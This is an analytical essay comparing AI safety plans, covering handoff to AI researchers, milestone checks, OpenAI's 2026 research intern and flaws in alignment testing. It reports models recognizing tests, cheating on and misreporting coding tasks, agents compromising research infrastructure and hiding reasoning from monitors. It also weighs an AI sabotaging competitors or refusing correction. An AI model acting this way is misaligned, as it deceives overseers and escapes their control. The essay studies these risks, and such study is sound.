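Forward work also relies on assumptions about the future, though they often go unstated. Shah and colleagues state theirs clearly. If anyone develops superintelligence, they expect bootstrapping to be a key part of making it safe, and they observe that only their first line of defence makes bootstrapping possible. Monitoring, the second, might stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but it wouldn't make the model try its best to align its successor. Someone who considered only the dangers of the next model might value the two defences equally. Working backward from later handovers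 gives a reason to put more effort into the first defence.

Without some goal in mind, researchers can also struggle to tell whether they are making progress. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's activity into parts that people may be able to understand. Researchers made the tools reproduce that activity more accurately, but the team admits in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it didn't know how much accuracy was enough, or for what. It learned far more by trying the tools on particular tasks. For example, the team had expected them to help detect things in unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

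The team now chooses a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and a "proxy task" on present models that should show progress towards it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero for misalignment on existing tests, largely because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the team never explains how to notice when a proxy task has stopped measuring the goal. The team does tell researchers to keep asking how this might happen, but that works only if somebody thinks of the failure that actually occurs. Backcasters have the same difficulty noticing when a milestone no longer measures progress towards their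 end state.

The assumption that progress will be gradual could be wrong. Shah and colleagues say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach if a new kind of AI replaced the present one. They also set aside "goal drift", in which an AI reasons its way to new concepts and its goals change as a result. In 2025 they judged that models learned too little during use for this to be a near-term danger. Goal drift is close to the change that Soares fears, and he doesn't expect much warning before it happens. A jump in capabilities could also come after a model's release, if an outsider found a way to draw out much greater capabilities than its developer had tested.

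Some preparations also take a long time, so waiting for evidence of a danger is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough to finish them. If the first signs of goal drift appeared a year before it became dangerous, and the theory needed to prevent it took six years to develop, the theory would come too late. Faster AI research might shorten the six years, but it would speed up a treaty much less, and children with enhanced intelligence would still need years to grow up.

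Anthropic's pessimistic scenario has the same problem. Anthropic says the signs that we are in it may be sudden and hard to spot, and it plans to sound the alarm if they appear. Governments could act on the alarm only if they already had the inspectors and chip records to enforce a halt, so somebody would have to build that system while the evidence still looked reassuring.

Planners who use backcasting can handle an uncertain goal by working back from several end states and revising them as they learn. Anthropic's three scenarios already come close to this. Forward work can also help planners choose their first actions, which is where backcasts are weakest. If both sides made these concessions, they would agree about much of the research, including work on better tests for scheming.

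### Two projects that would divide them

They would still disagree about some projects. Suppose a team wants to search transcripts from a model's training for strange behaviour, with no theory about what it will find. Nanda's team gives searches like this as an example of useful exploration, provided the researchers stop after a couple of weeks to check whether they have found anything. A strict forward-working funder would pay for the search because it is cheap and might reveal a failure nobody had imagined, but a strict backcaster would refuse because nobody could say which later step needed the results.

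Another team wants several years to develop a theory of when an AI would keep its original goal while inventing new concepts. A funder working backward from superintelligence would fund this, because a superintelligence will almost certainly invent new concepts and its alignment has to survive them. A funder working forward would refuse, because present models don't show the problem clearly enough to test the theory. The second funder would reconsider if models began to revise their goals during long tasks, but the first would want the theory finished by then.

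## What final state each agenda assumes

Plans that work backward from a future differ widely in which future they choose. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sorts outcomes by whether people keep control of AI and whether they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. He calls it "victory" if they do both, and "costly non-failure" if they keep control but give up some of the main benefits. He would prefer victory but thinks people should settle for costly non-failure if they have to.

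Carlsmith defines loss of control as AI systems seeking power in ways their developers and users didn't intend and ending up dominating the world, whether or not the systems work together. He doesn't count it as a loss of control if people freely choose to give AI power, even if that turns out badly. Orthogonal's plan, in which an AI leaves human control because its makers want it to, could therefore end in victory.

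The benefits are whatever a superintelligence could do for people if it tried to help and they let it, such as curing diseases. People might get most of these benefits without building one, by using brain emulations or fast AI that is only somewhat smarter than humans. Whether a pause counts as victory may therefore depend on the level at which AI development stops. Under *Plan A*, the United States and China could stop indefinitely at expert-level AI and still have extremely rapid economic growth, which might count as victory. MIRI's halt would stop AI well short of that level, so it would avoid failure but forgo many of these benefits for as long as it lasted.

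A victory may also be brief, since one company could have safe access to superintelligence while a reckless competitor is about to lose control of its own. Carlsmith accepts this because he wants to separate the technical problem from what people do with the solution. He adds that the company would at least have a superintelligence to help it deal with the competitor.

### Where the end states differ

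Some plans aim for AI that obeys people, and others aim for AI with good values. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, recommends working on both but warns that they can conflict. An AI with good values might restrain a selfish leader, and if it did seize power, it might treat people well. But it might also refuse a correction it thought was wrong, and people would most need to correct it if its values were faulty. Forethought expects companies to prefer AI that makes predictable, conventional moral judgements to AI that is unsure about ethics and tries to find the right answer.

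Carlsmith doesn't think AI has to share all the values that people would hold after ideal reflection. That would be necessary if a superintelligence was bound to pursue its goals without limit and resist all correction, and if even a small error in those goals would ruin the future, but he assumes none of this. He thinks it would probably help to give the AI rules, such as not lying, and to limit what it can do.

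Plans also differ on whether one AI project should dominate. MIRI analyses a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls AI development everywhere. MIRI rates this plan's risks of war and of a lasting bad regime as high. Forethought likewise warns that whoever controls the first superintelligence might become something like a world government. *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI*, from the non-profit Foresight Institute, maps research towards the opposite outcome, in which many AI systems cooperate securely.

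Having many systems could be dangerous too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which many groups own AI that follows orders and can rapidly improve itself. A vicious group might order its AI to attack first while less vicious groups were still hoping for peace. The essay predicts that the first groups with such AI will foresee this and probably try to stop it from spreading, even at some risk. If so, a world meant to have many systems might end up with one or a few.

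A third choice is whether people stay in charge. In *What Success Might Look Like*, Alice is the chief executive of a company whose superintelligence does research far beyond her understanding. Her AI assistant, Bob, spends the night finding ways to explain it to her, and AIs from another company check his work. Charlie, a human official, questions Bob and gives him feedback, but couldn't tell if Bob were lying. Alice can make real decisions only if most of the AIs around her are honest. This end state may therefore require AIs to be almost as well aligned as they would need to be if AI governed. Its main advantage is that people can change their minds about what the AI should do.

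*Plan A* divides control between people and AI. In Scott Alexander's example on Astral Codex Ten, the AI would refuse if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason.

The fourth choice is how much of the result people can undo. *What Success Might Look Like* calls an AI's goal "static" if people set it once and for all, and "fully dynamic" if they can always change it. A "semi-static" goal is a permanent procedure that the AI follows to work out what to aim for. An example is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay favors a fully dynamic goal because human values are vague and keep changing. People could still adopt an excellent permanent goal if they later discovered one.

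Decisions about property and institutions can also be final. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the epilogue of *AI 2040*, in which people hold permanent property rights over cosmic resources and today's distribution of wealth affects who ends up owning galaxies. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. It cites Intelsat, an international satellite network whose members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Countries outside the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary.

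Temporary safeguards might expire at a dangerous moment. Convergence Analysis asks for an endgame expected to last for centuries, while Carlsmith thinks seeking permanent safety means trying to control the future too much.

Plans differ on how capable AI needs to become. Carlsmith aims for the least capable system that counts as a superintelligence, which could then help people decide whether to go further. *The Checklist* proposes stopping sooner, at AI that could replace top human experts without being much cleverer than they are. Preferably, the AI would be less clever than those experts and make up for it with speed and knowledge. *The Checklist* also favors having more than three years before anyone has to build substantially superhuman AI.

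The main plans combine these choices as follows.

| Plan | End state | Who is in control | What happens to competitors | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | An aligned superintelligence that earlier AI systems helped to align | Its developers at first, with AI doing more and more of the work they can't follow | Governments or new institutions would have to deal with them | Whose instructions or values the superintelligence follows |
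| Slowed handoff | AI that people can trust to build and align its successors | *Plan A*: AI over such things as nuclear weapons, human leaders over policy. Plan C: AI over strategy | *Plan A*: they catch up under a shared limit. Plan C: the AI deals with them | Which values the AI has, and how it settles moral questions |
| Theory first | AI that pursues human values, or a goal written in mathematics | In Orthogonal's version, the AI. Wentworth's version is less definite | In Orthogonal's version, the AI has to save the world from them | How to hold them back until the theory is ready |
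| Formal guarantees | Powerful AI everywhere has to prove that its actions are safe | The people who write the specifications | They have to use gatekeepers too | Which effects on society count as harm, and how to make everyone take part |
| Halt and enhancement | A superintelligence that enhanced humans have worked out how to align | Governments during the halt, then perhaps the enhanced humans | Governments forbid and inspect their work | What the enhanced humans would build, and for whom |
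| Working forward | None fixed: each new system should be safe enough to use | The developers, within the law | They need safeguards of their own | What to do about the new risks of superintelligence |

Gaps in the last column are not necessarily mistakes. Shah and colleagues left theirs deliberately, and MIRI lists "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

### What the AI might do about competitors

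A company that has handed over to a trustworthy AI may still have competitors about to build a dangerous one. In their roadmap for Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways the AI could prevent this.

The AI could find an alignment method that works on much more capable systems and give it to the competitors. They would probably use it if it required little extra time or resources, and the world would then have many aligned superintelligences. If it required a lot more, competitors in a hurry would probably reject it, and the AI would have to try something else.

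One alternative is to outrace them, first by improving its own software and then by rapidly developing physical technology. But the extra work that safety requires slows the leader down too. If a company is six months ahead and its alignment method halves its speed, a competitor that takes no precautions will catch up in a year.

The AI could also persuade governments to ban everyone but the leading company from building advanced AI, which would give it a monopoly, or to make all developers use the expensive method. Finally, the AI could sabotage competitors by hacking their systems or making those systems secretly loyal to the leading company. In the most extreme version, the company uses its AI to take over the world.

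Greenblatt and Larsen's four outcomes would produce very different societies. If a cheap method spreads, many companies and countries might share power, whereas after a successful takeover one company would hold nearly all of it. Under the roadmap, the AI decides strategy after the handoff, so the people who carry out the plan may not know which society they are working towards. They could rule some out beforehand. Forethought recommends making AI follow the law and refuse to help with coups. These restrictions would exclude a takeover and most kinds of sabotage, but they would also leave the AI with fewer ways to stop a reckless competitor.

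In another option, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation", the leading company stops making its AI more capable, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can give to whoever makes the handoff. They think a company's leaders would be quite unlikely to agree to this.

### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Even if every powerful AI were aligned, the future could still be bad. The people the AI serves may intend harm. Carlsmith would count it as "victory" even if a totalitarian government had superintelligence and used it mainly for bad purposes, because the government could have used it well. People with better intentions could also make lasting mistakes. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, and companies that profit from owning them would have a reason to train them not to ask for rights. Countries might let whoever first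 reaches the resources of space keep them forever. Forethought suggests a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people do on each challenge. If they did perfectly on alignment but only half as well as possible on three others, they would achieve an eighth of the future's potential value. The model treats the challenges as independent, which may be too pessimistic, because aligned AI could give people good advice about the others. But the people in power would have to want that advice and act on it.

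### Leaving the rest to AI

Several plans leave these questions to AI. A writer at the AI Futures Project told a reader that having AI solve the remaining philosophical problems was "basically the right move". Alexander suggests that each country might give AI its own values, or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would then settle any conflicts by bargaining in ways people couldn't follow.

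A plan that ends with "then AI solves it" specifies who would decide, but not what a good decision would be. A planner can't work backward from "whatever the AI chooses", because that description fits terrible futures as well as wonderful ones.

The best reply is that a trustworthy successor is a definite target, and a much smaller one than a good future. Parents who name a guardian in their will have to judge the guardian, but they don't have to plan the rest of their child's upbringing. Carlsmith similarly wants people to have safe, superintelligent help with what comes next, and writes that "It is not for us to solve the whole future". If such an AI did its best and still found no safe way to build a more capable one, people working alone wouldn't have found one either.

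The target may also be easier to hit than a complete set of correct values. Forethought argues that an AI with a slightly mistaken way of thinking about ethics might discover and correct its mistake, while an AI with slightly mistaken values would probably want to keep them.

This reply works only if the plan describes the successor well enough for people to recognize it. The reader of *The Checklist* who wanted to stop at expert-level AI pointed out that ruling out serious misalignment isn't enough. The AI must also have good judgement and really try, even on questions whose answers are nearly impossible to check. A plan that requires only that the AI isn't scheming therefore describes the successor too loosely. Greenblatt's target, an AI comparable to the best human safety researchers, is much more definite.

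Before the successor exists, people must also decide whose orders it will follow and when it may refuse. A treaty or company charter signed beforehand could limit what it can change. People can ask weaker AI for advice on these decisions, but they can't leave them to an AI they haven't built yet.

### When different goals call for opposite work

If a company discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, the transparency that Kokotajlo recommended to 80,000 Hours would require it to publish the method. Under Plan C, the company would keep the method secret and protect it from spies, because it needs its lead in order to pause. If it published the method and no international deal followed, it might have no time left to make its AI safe. But keeping the method secret after a deal would undermine the transparency that *Plan A* depends on.

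Larsen helped write both plans, so this conflict needn't come from a disagreement about values. He and his colleagues think governments probably won't adopt *Plan A*, and a company has to act before it knows whether they will. It can keep a method secret now and publish it once there is a deal, but it can't undo publication.

Training AI to follow instructions and training it to have good values conflict in a similar way. Suppose a model's owner orders it to abandon a project that it correctly believes will save lives. A team that wants people always to be able to correct AI would reward the model for stopping, while a team preparing AI to govern might reward it for refusing, at least in extreme cases. Forethought suggests that AI that people can correct and contain would partly resolve this conflict by giving them time to get its values right. They could first teach it to obey and later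 trust its judgement, provided they kept the power to retrain it.

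## Whether the milestones can be checked

A plan can have an excellent end state and still fail because its developers think they have reached a milestone when they haven't. They will then take the next step anyway, and in several of these plans the next step is to trust an AI with more power. Four questions help to show how far a milestone can be checked:

1. Did anyone define it before the event?
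2. Can people observe whether it has happened?
3. Does someone other than its owner judge it?
4. Does passing it deliver what the next step needs?

People who define a milestone after the event can fit the definition to whatever happened. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) tries to avoid this with two thresholds, agreed on by participants at a workshop, for AI that does AI research by itself. Each has measurable indicators, so that developers can prepare before crossing it.

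A milestone is hardest to observe when it concerns an AI's motives, since a scheming AI and an honest one may give the same answers in every test. An outside judge matters because a company has investors and customers to impress when it declares success. The fourth question, whether passing the test shows the ability that matters, is easy to forget. For example, a learner driver can pass a well-defined theory test, marked by an independent examiner, and still be unable to park.

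The milestones in the main plans do very differently on these questions.

| Milestone | Defined beforehand? | Observable? | Outside judge? | Delivers what the next step needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan A*: inspectors find about 98.5 per cent of AI chips | Yes | Largely, though the total is an estimate | Yes, the other government | It makes limits enforceable, but doesn't make the AI safe |
| Formal guarantees: an AI's proof passes the checker | Yes | Yes | Yes, anyone can rerun the checker | Only if the world model and specification are right |
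| OpenAI: an automated research intern | Yes, but the wording changed | Partly | No | For well-defined tasks only |
| Bootstrapping: the first automated researcher isn't scheming | Yes | Only indirectly | Not necessarily | Only if it can also help judge its successor |
| Plan C: AI reaches Min-H | Only by what it would make possible | Partly | Probably only the company | Yes, if the AI is also aligned |
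| Halt: researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can safely resume | Loosely | Partly, through their record of solving problems | Yes, governments | Yes, if the confidence is right |

The easiest milestones to check concern proofs and chips. Inspectors can trace chips through the sales records that Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that *Plan A* also needs honest expert-level AI, and inspectors can't count honesty the way they count chips. The halt postpones the same difficulty, since MIRI would keep it in place until the field had "justified confidence", and somebody would still have to decide when that point had been reached.

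### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set a public deadline for one of its milestones, and that deadline has passed. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that he also said OpenAI might "totally fail at this goal". On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had built the intern.

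The definition of the intern had narrowed by the time of the announcement. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), published in March, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that people could give tasks that would take a person a few days. The announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" may only spell out what the company had always meant, since interns usually work under direction. But they make the target easier to hit, and they leave out the work of deciding what to study.

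Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the new figure as three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured how long agents ran rather than what they produced, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) treats the figure as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, which is different from how many researchers agents could replace.

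The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a great deal over that period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

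Other measures better reflect the quality of the work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are a day's work at most, whereas the definition includes tasks of a few days. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

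None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim, because a human intern needs help too. But the definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as failure. Gear Live (2026) points out that the company chose the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged whether it had met the goal. Independent evaluators exist, such as METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, but OpenAI's announcement names no outside evaluator. The company does call its measurements preliminary, and it wants AI developers to be required to report such progress publicly.

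The intern matters to bootstrapping because OpenAI expects that an automated researcher could also do alignment research. Yet none of the measures it published separates alignment from other work, and the success rates cover only tasks for which the classifier could find a clear outcome. Everyone can see whether an agent has repaired a broken training run, but if an agent argues that a certain test really measures honesty, there may be no outcome to find, and the classifier would leave the task out. The announcement is therefore decent evidence that AI can do much of the coding and experimenting in alignment research, but almost no evidence that it can judge what the experiments mean. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that is aligned and fully able to improve itself.

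### Why Min-H is hard to measure

OpenAI's intern milestone is fairly easy to observe, but reaching it gives little assurance about the next step. Greenblatt and Larsen define Min-H as AI capable enough for a handoff, so nobody can tell whether an AI has reached it without knowing what a handoff requires.

A flying school could define a student as ready to fly alone if a solo flight would go well. Instructors can apply this standard because they know which skills mattered when thousands of earlier students flew alone. But nobody has handed AI development over to an AI, so there is no similar experience to draw on. Greenblatt doesn't know, for instance, whether the AI would have to learn from a few examples as well as the best human experts do.

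Part of Min-H is measurable. The AI must be able to automate AI research, and a company could test this by checking whether its research kept the same pace when people stopped contributing. But the AI also has to make good strategic decisions and do conceptual work in fields where feedback is poor. In Redwood Research's essay on the handoff, Greenblatt explains that tests would have to predict how the AI does on tasks that people couldn't have checked, in conditions they "can't afford to run even once". After a handoff, thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies might work together for months, and a test on that scale would take up a large part of the company's computing power. Some of the AI's jobs, such as building a smarter AI or persuading a government to change course, are too risky or expensive to carry out as a test.

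Greenblatt still thinks tests could help developers improve the AI. They could mostly use tests that need few resources, and occasionally check the results with more accurate tests that need more. He doesn't expect this to provide high assurance. The AI would have the same difficulty after the handoff, because it wouldn't know how much effort to put into making itself and its successors more reliable.

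He therefore suggests that a company hand over to an AI when its best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives, a comparison it could make at any time. This is easier to judge than whether a handoff is safe. But he notes that if the company is running out of time, handing over could be the better option even when the risk is still extreme. A company could therefore follow his advice correctly and hand over to an AI that it seriously doubted.

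### How convincing research can be wrong

People could try to settle such doubts by having AI do much more safety research. In a May 2026 paper for the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues explain why this might make a company more confident without settling the doubts. They assume that the AI doing the research isn't scheming, and they set aside the case where it finds no way to align its successor and everyone knows it. They worry that the company will wrongly believe it has succeeded.

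The argument starts from a difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task doesn't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. Most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't write down a rule for recognizing one. The hard-to-supervise tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

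Science has always included such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists could recover from the mistake because it did no great harm before they corrected it. If a company wrongly concludes that an AI is safe, it may release the AI before anyone finds the error, and the release could be catastrophic.

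Alignment researchers also can't directly measure what they care about, because they can't give a powerful AI a real opportunity to seize power and see whether it does. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental one in giving AI good motives. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the AI that the company wants to use, and combine the results into an overall safety assessment. Both tasks are hard to supervise, and so is deciding which research to do next.

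AI would take over these judgements gradually. At first, humans would write the assessment while AI ran experiments. But even an agent that only searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests, and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Later, AI would both invent measures of alignment and try to improve a model's score on them, so one badly chosen measure could spoil all the research that used it.

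Humans make errors in alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research are likely to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI makes mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file whose name gives the test away to the model under examination. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer may not look for it.
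- Copies of one model share their training and their blind spots, so their studies can all be wrong in the same way.
- AI can produce more research than people can read carefully, and a large body of studies can depend on one another in ways that nobody sees.
- A method for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite cheating and false reports by models from early 2026. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 per cent of the time. These results show that models can misreport their work when a task is too hard for them. They don't show how often errors escape notice, because the testers caught these cases.

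Nobody has measured how many undetected errors AI-made alignment research contains, and doing so would be difficult. In one experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. This would give a detection rate for planted errors, but the errors that AI makes by accident might be quite different.

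### Two remedies and their gaps

People can't count on correcting these errors later, so Bowkis and colleagues want AI that does hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. More training on human feedback won't achieve this, because people often approve wrong answers on such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

It is hard to check whether an AI's skill generalises from tasks that people can mark to tasks they can't. Suppose developers want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict how models will score on existing honesty tests, since the scores are easy to check. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI will learn to predict a bad measure. People would also have to judge the experiments it designs to find out whether its skill has carried over, which they couldn't do in the first place. They could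 avoid this if they understood generalisation well enough to predict it, but that would take a great deal of theoretical and experimental work.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which often means breaking a judgement into parts that are easier to check. Some parts would still be hard. For example, an expert might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the company's next model, and other experts might disagree. Breaking up the judgement still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

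Putting the parts back together is also difficult. In a debate between two AI systems, a judge may be able to reject a whole argument after finding one false step, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and existing methods don't satisfactorily account for what those pieces have in common. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper making this criticism, was also the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate.

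Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI replace a huge body of research with a few new studies that contain most of the same information, which people could check much more thoroughly. The AI would score well if another AI could use the new studies to predict the conclusions of the old ones. But if the old conclusions were all wrong for the same reason, new studies that predicted them accurately would repeat the mistake.

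### How five tests can share one flaw

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model is misaligned. It runs five tests. A misaligned model passes each test 20 per cent of the time, and an aligned model, for simplicity, always passes. The new model passes all five.

If the tests are independent, the chance that a misaligned model would pass them all is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. The remaining risk that the model is misaligned is

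(0.3 × 0.00032) / (0.3 × 0.00032 + 0.7) ≈ 0.00014,

which is about 0.01 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all useless. Perhaps they work only if the model doesn't realize that it is in a test. Each test still misses 20 per cent of misaligned models overall, so none of them looks any worse than before. Half of the misses now come from the shared flaw, and half from ordinary errors that occur independently when the flaw is absent. The chance that a misaligned model would pass all five is

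0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^5 ≈ 0.10002.

The remaining risk is therefore

(0.3 × 0.10002) / (0.3 × 0.10002 + 0.7) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 per cent. That is roughly 300 times the risk with independent tests.

| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if they may share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.014% | 4.1% |

After the second test, further tests of the same kind hardly reduce the risk. A thousand of them would leave it at 4.1 per cent, but adding one test that couldn't share their flaw would reduce it to about 0.9 per cent, even with the same 20 per cent miss rate. The run of passes should also raise the company's estimate of the chance that its tests share the flaw, from 10 to about 14 per cent, because every model passes a useless test.

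The company can't get the 10 per cent directly from its results, so someone has to estimate it, which is another hard-to-supervise task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how a model acquires its character. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless. A reader might notice that shared assumption, but other links between papers are harder to see. Three papers could depend on one another even if no two of them seemed related. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

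In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls a similar difficulty the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who passed many drug tests while doping. Armstrong's passes were poor evidence that he was clean, because he had learned to avoid detection. Some AI systems might likewise learn to hide dangerous behaviour, which could make several tests fail at once.

Joshua Clymer is more hopeful. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he imagines a varied group of AI simulations of Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would probably go wrong in slightly different ways and could correct one another. Variety helps because it reduces the chance of a shared flaw, but simulations run on one model would still share most of its training. Clymer also thinks people could detect an AI that planned to behave well until they asked it to build its successor.

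Detecting such a plan may also be getting harder. Developers have relied on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Kahn reports Pachocki's warning that the reliability of this method is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manipulate what it writes, and some models can finish complicated tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests that depend on reading a model's reasoning now share this weakness.

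### What partial checks can rule out

A check may show that a plan is unsafe even if it can't show that the plan is safe. In the example above, an aligned model always passes, so a single failure would prove that the model was misaligned. The shared flaw wouldn't affect this conclusion, because it can only hide problems. Real tests give false alarms, but even if an aligned model failed a test 5 per cent of the time, one failure would raise the risk of misalignment from 30 to 87 per cent, which is ample reason to stop.

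The same reasoning applies to whole plans, which can be checked in some ways without a complete theory of alignment. If an AI can't rediscover good safety research that its developers kept out of its training data, the company shouldn't hand over to it, even if it writes code well. If reviewers with AI help can't find errors that another team has planted, the company shouldn't rely on them to approve a new model. If the two governments hide some chips as an exercise and inspectors miss a fifth of them, *Plan A* needs better inspections before it can begin.

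OpenAI had two failures of this kind in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, though some other training resumed under stronger controls. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened restrictions on Astra after early evidence that the model might have reached the company's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI had already defined that level, and it acted on incomplete evidence.

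In the week after the second response, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers used more on other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The response therefore slowed the research much less than the 59.2 per cent figure suggests. A failed check can stop a particular experiment without giving people much more time to solve the problem it revealed.

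A check also rules out much less if developers keep retraining a model until it passes. The retraining may fix the problem, or it may teach the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Greenblatt therefore wants developers to avoid fitting the AI too closely to their tests, and to prefer methods they have some reason to expect to work. They would have to do this under pressure to pass the check.

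Some of an AI's judgements, such as forecasts, become easier to check with time. Developers could ask an AI to predict the results of experiments that would take months, and see how often it was right before trusting its advice on strategy. Under *Plan A* they would have years to do this. A company with a six-month lead could check only short-term predictions before it had to decide whether to trust the AI.

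Ruling out bad plans doesn't guarantee that a good one is left. If every available AI failed its tests, governments that had already agreed to slow down could wait, but a company in Plan C could wait only until its competitors caught up. By Greenblatt's comparison, it might then be right for the company to hand over to an AI that had failed.

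## What experiments with automated alignment researchers have found

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic ran two direct tests of whether AI can do the alignment research that bootstrapping and the planned handoff require. They gave teams of Claude agents alignment problems and let them propose methods, run experiments and learn from the results. The agents outscored human researchers both times, although neither test compared them on equal terms. Jan Leike, who had proposed this use of AI while at OpenAI, co-authored the first study.

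### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to train AI that knows more than they do. Some of the answers they gave it would be wrong, and an AI that learned to copy the mistakes would be no better than its teachers. Researchers can study this problem now by using a small model in place of the people. The small model labels a set of examples, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They call this weak-to-strong supervision, and it succeeds if the larger model ends up better than its teacher.

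That can happen because the larger model has already learned a good deal. Suppose the teacher has to pick the better of two chatbot replies and tends to favour the longer one. Its labels will fit the rule "longer is better" more closely than they fit the truth. But the research group EleutherAI explains that the student may already have been more inclined to give correct answers before it saw those labels, and so learn to pick the better reply instead of the longer one.

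Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *C* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65 per cent with the teacher's labels, its PGR is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

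### Nine agents and a hidden test set

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR. The teacher and student were small, freely available Qwen models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and their task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Each Claude agent had its own workspace and shared its findings and code with the others. The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

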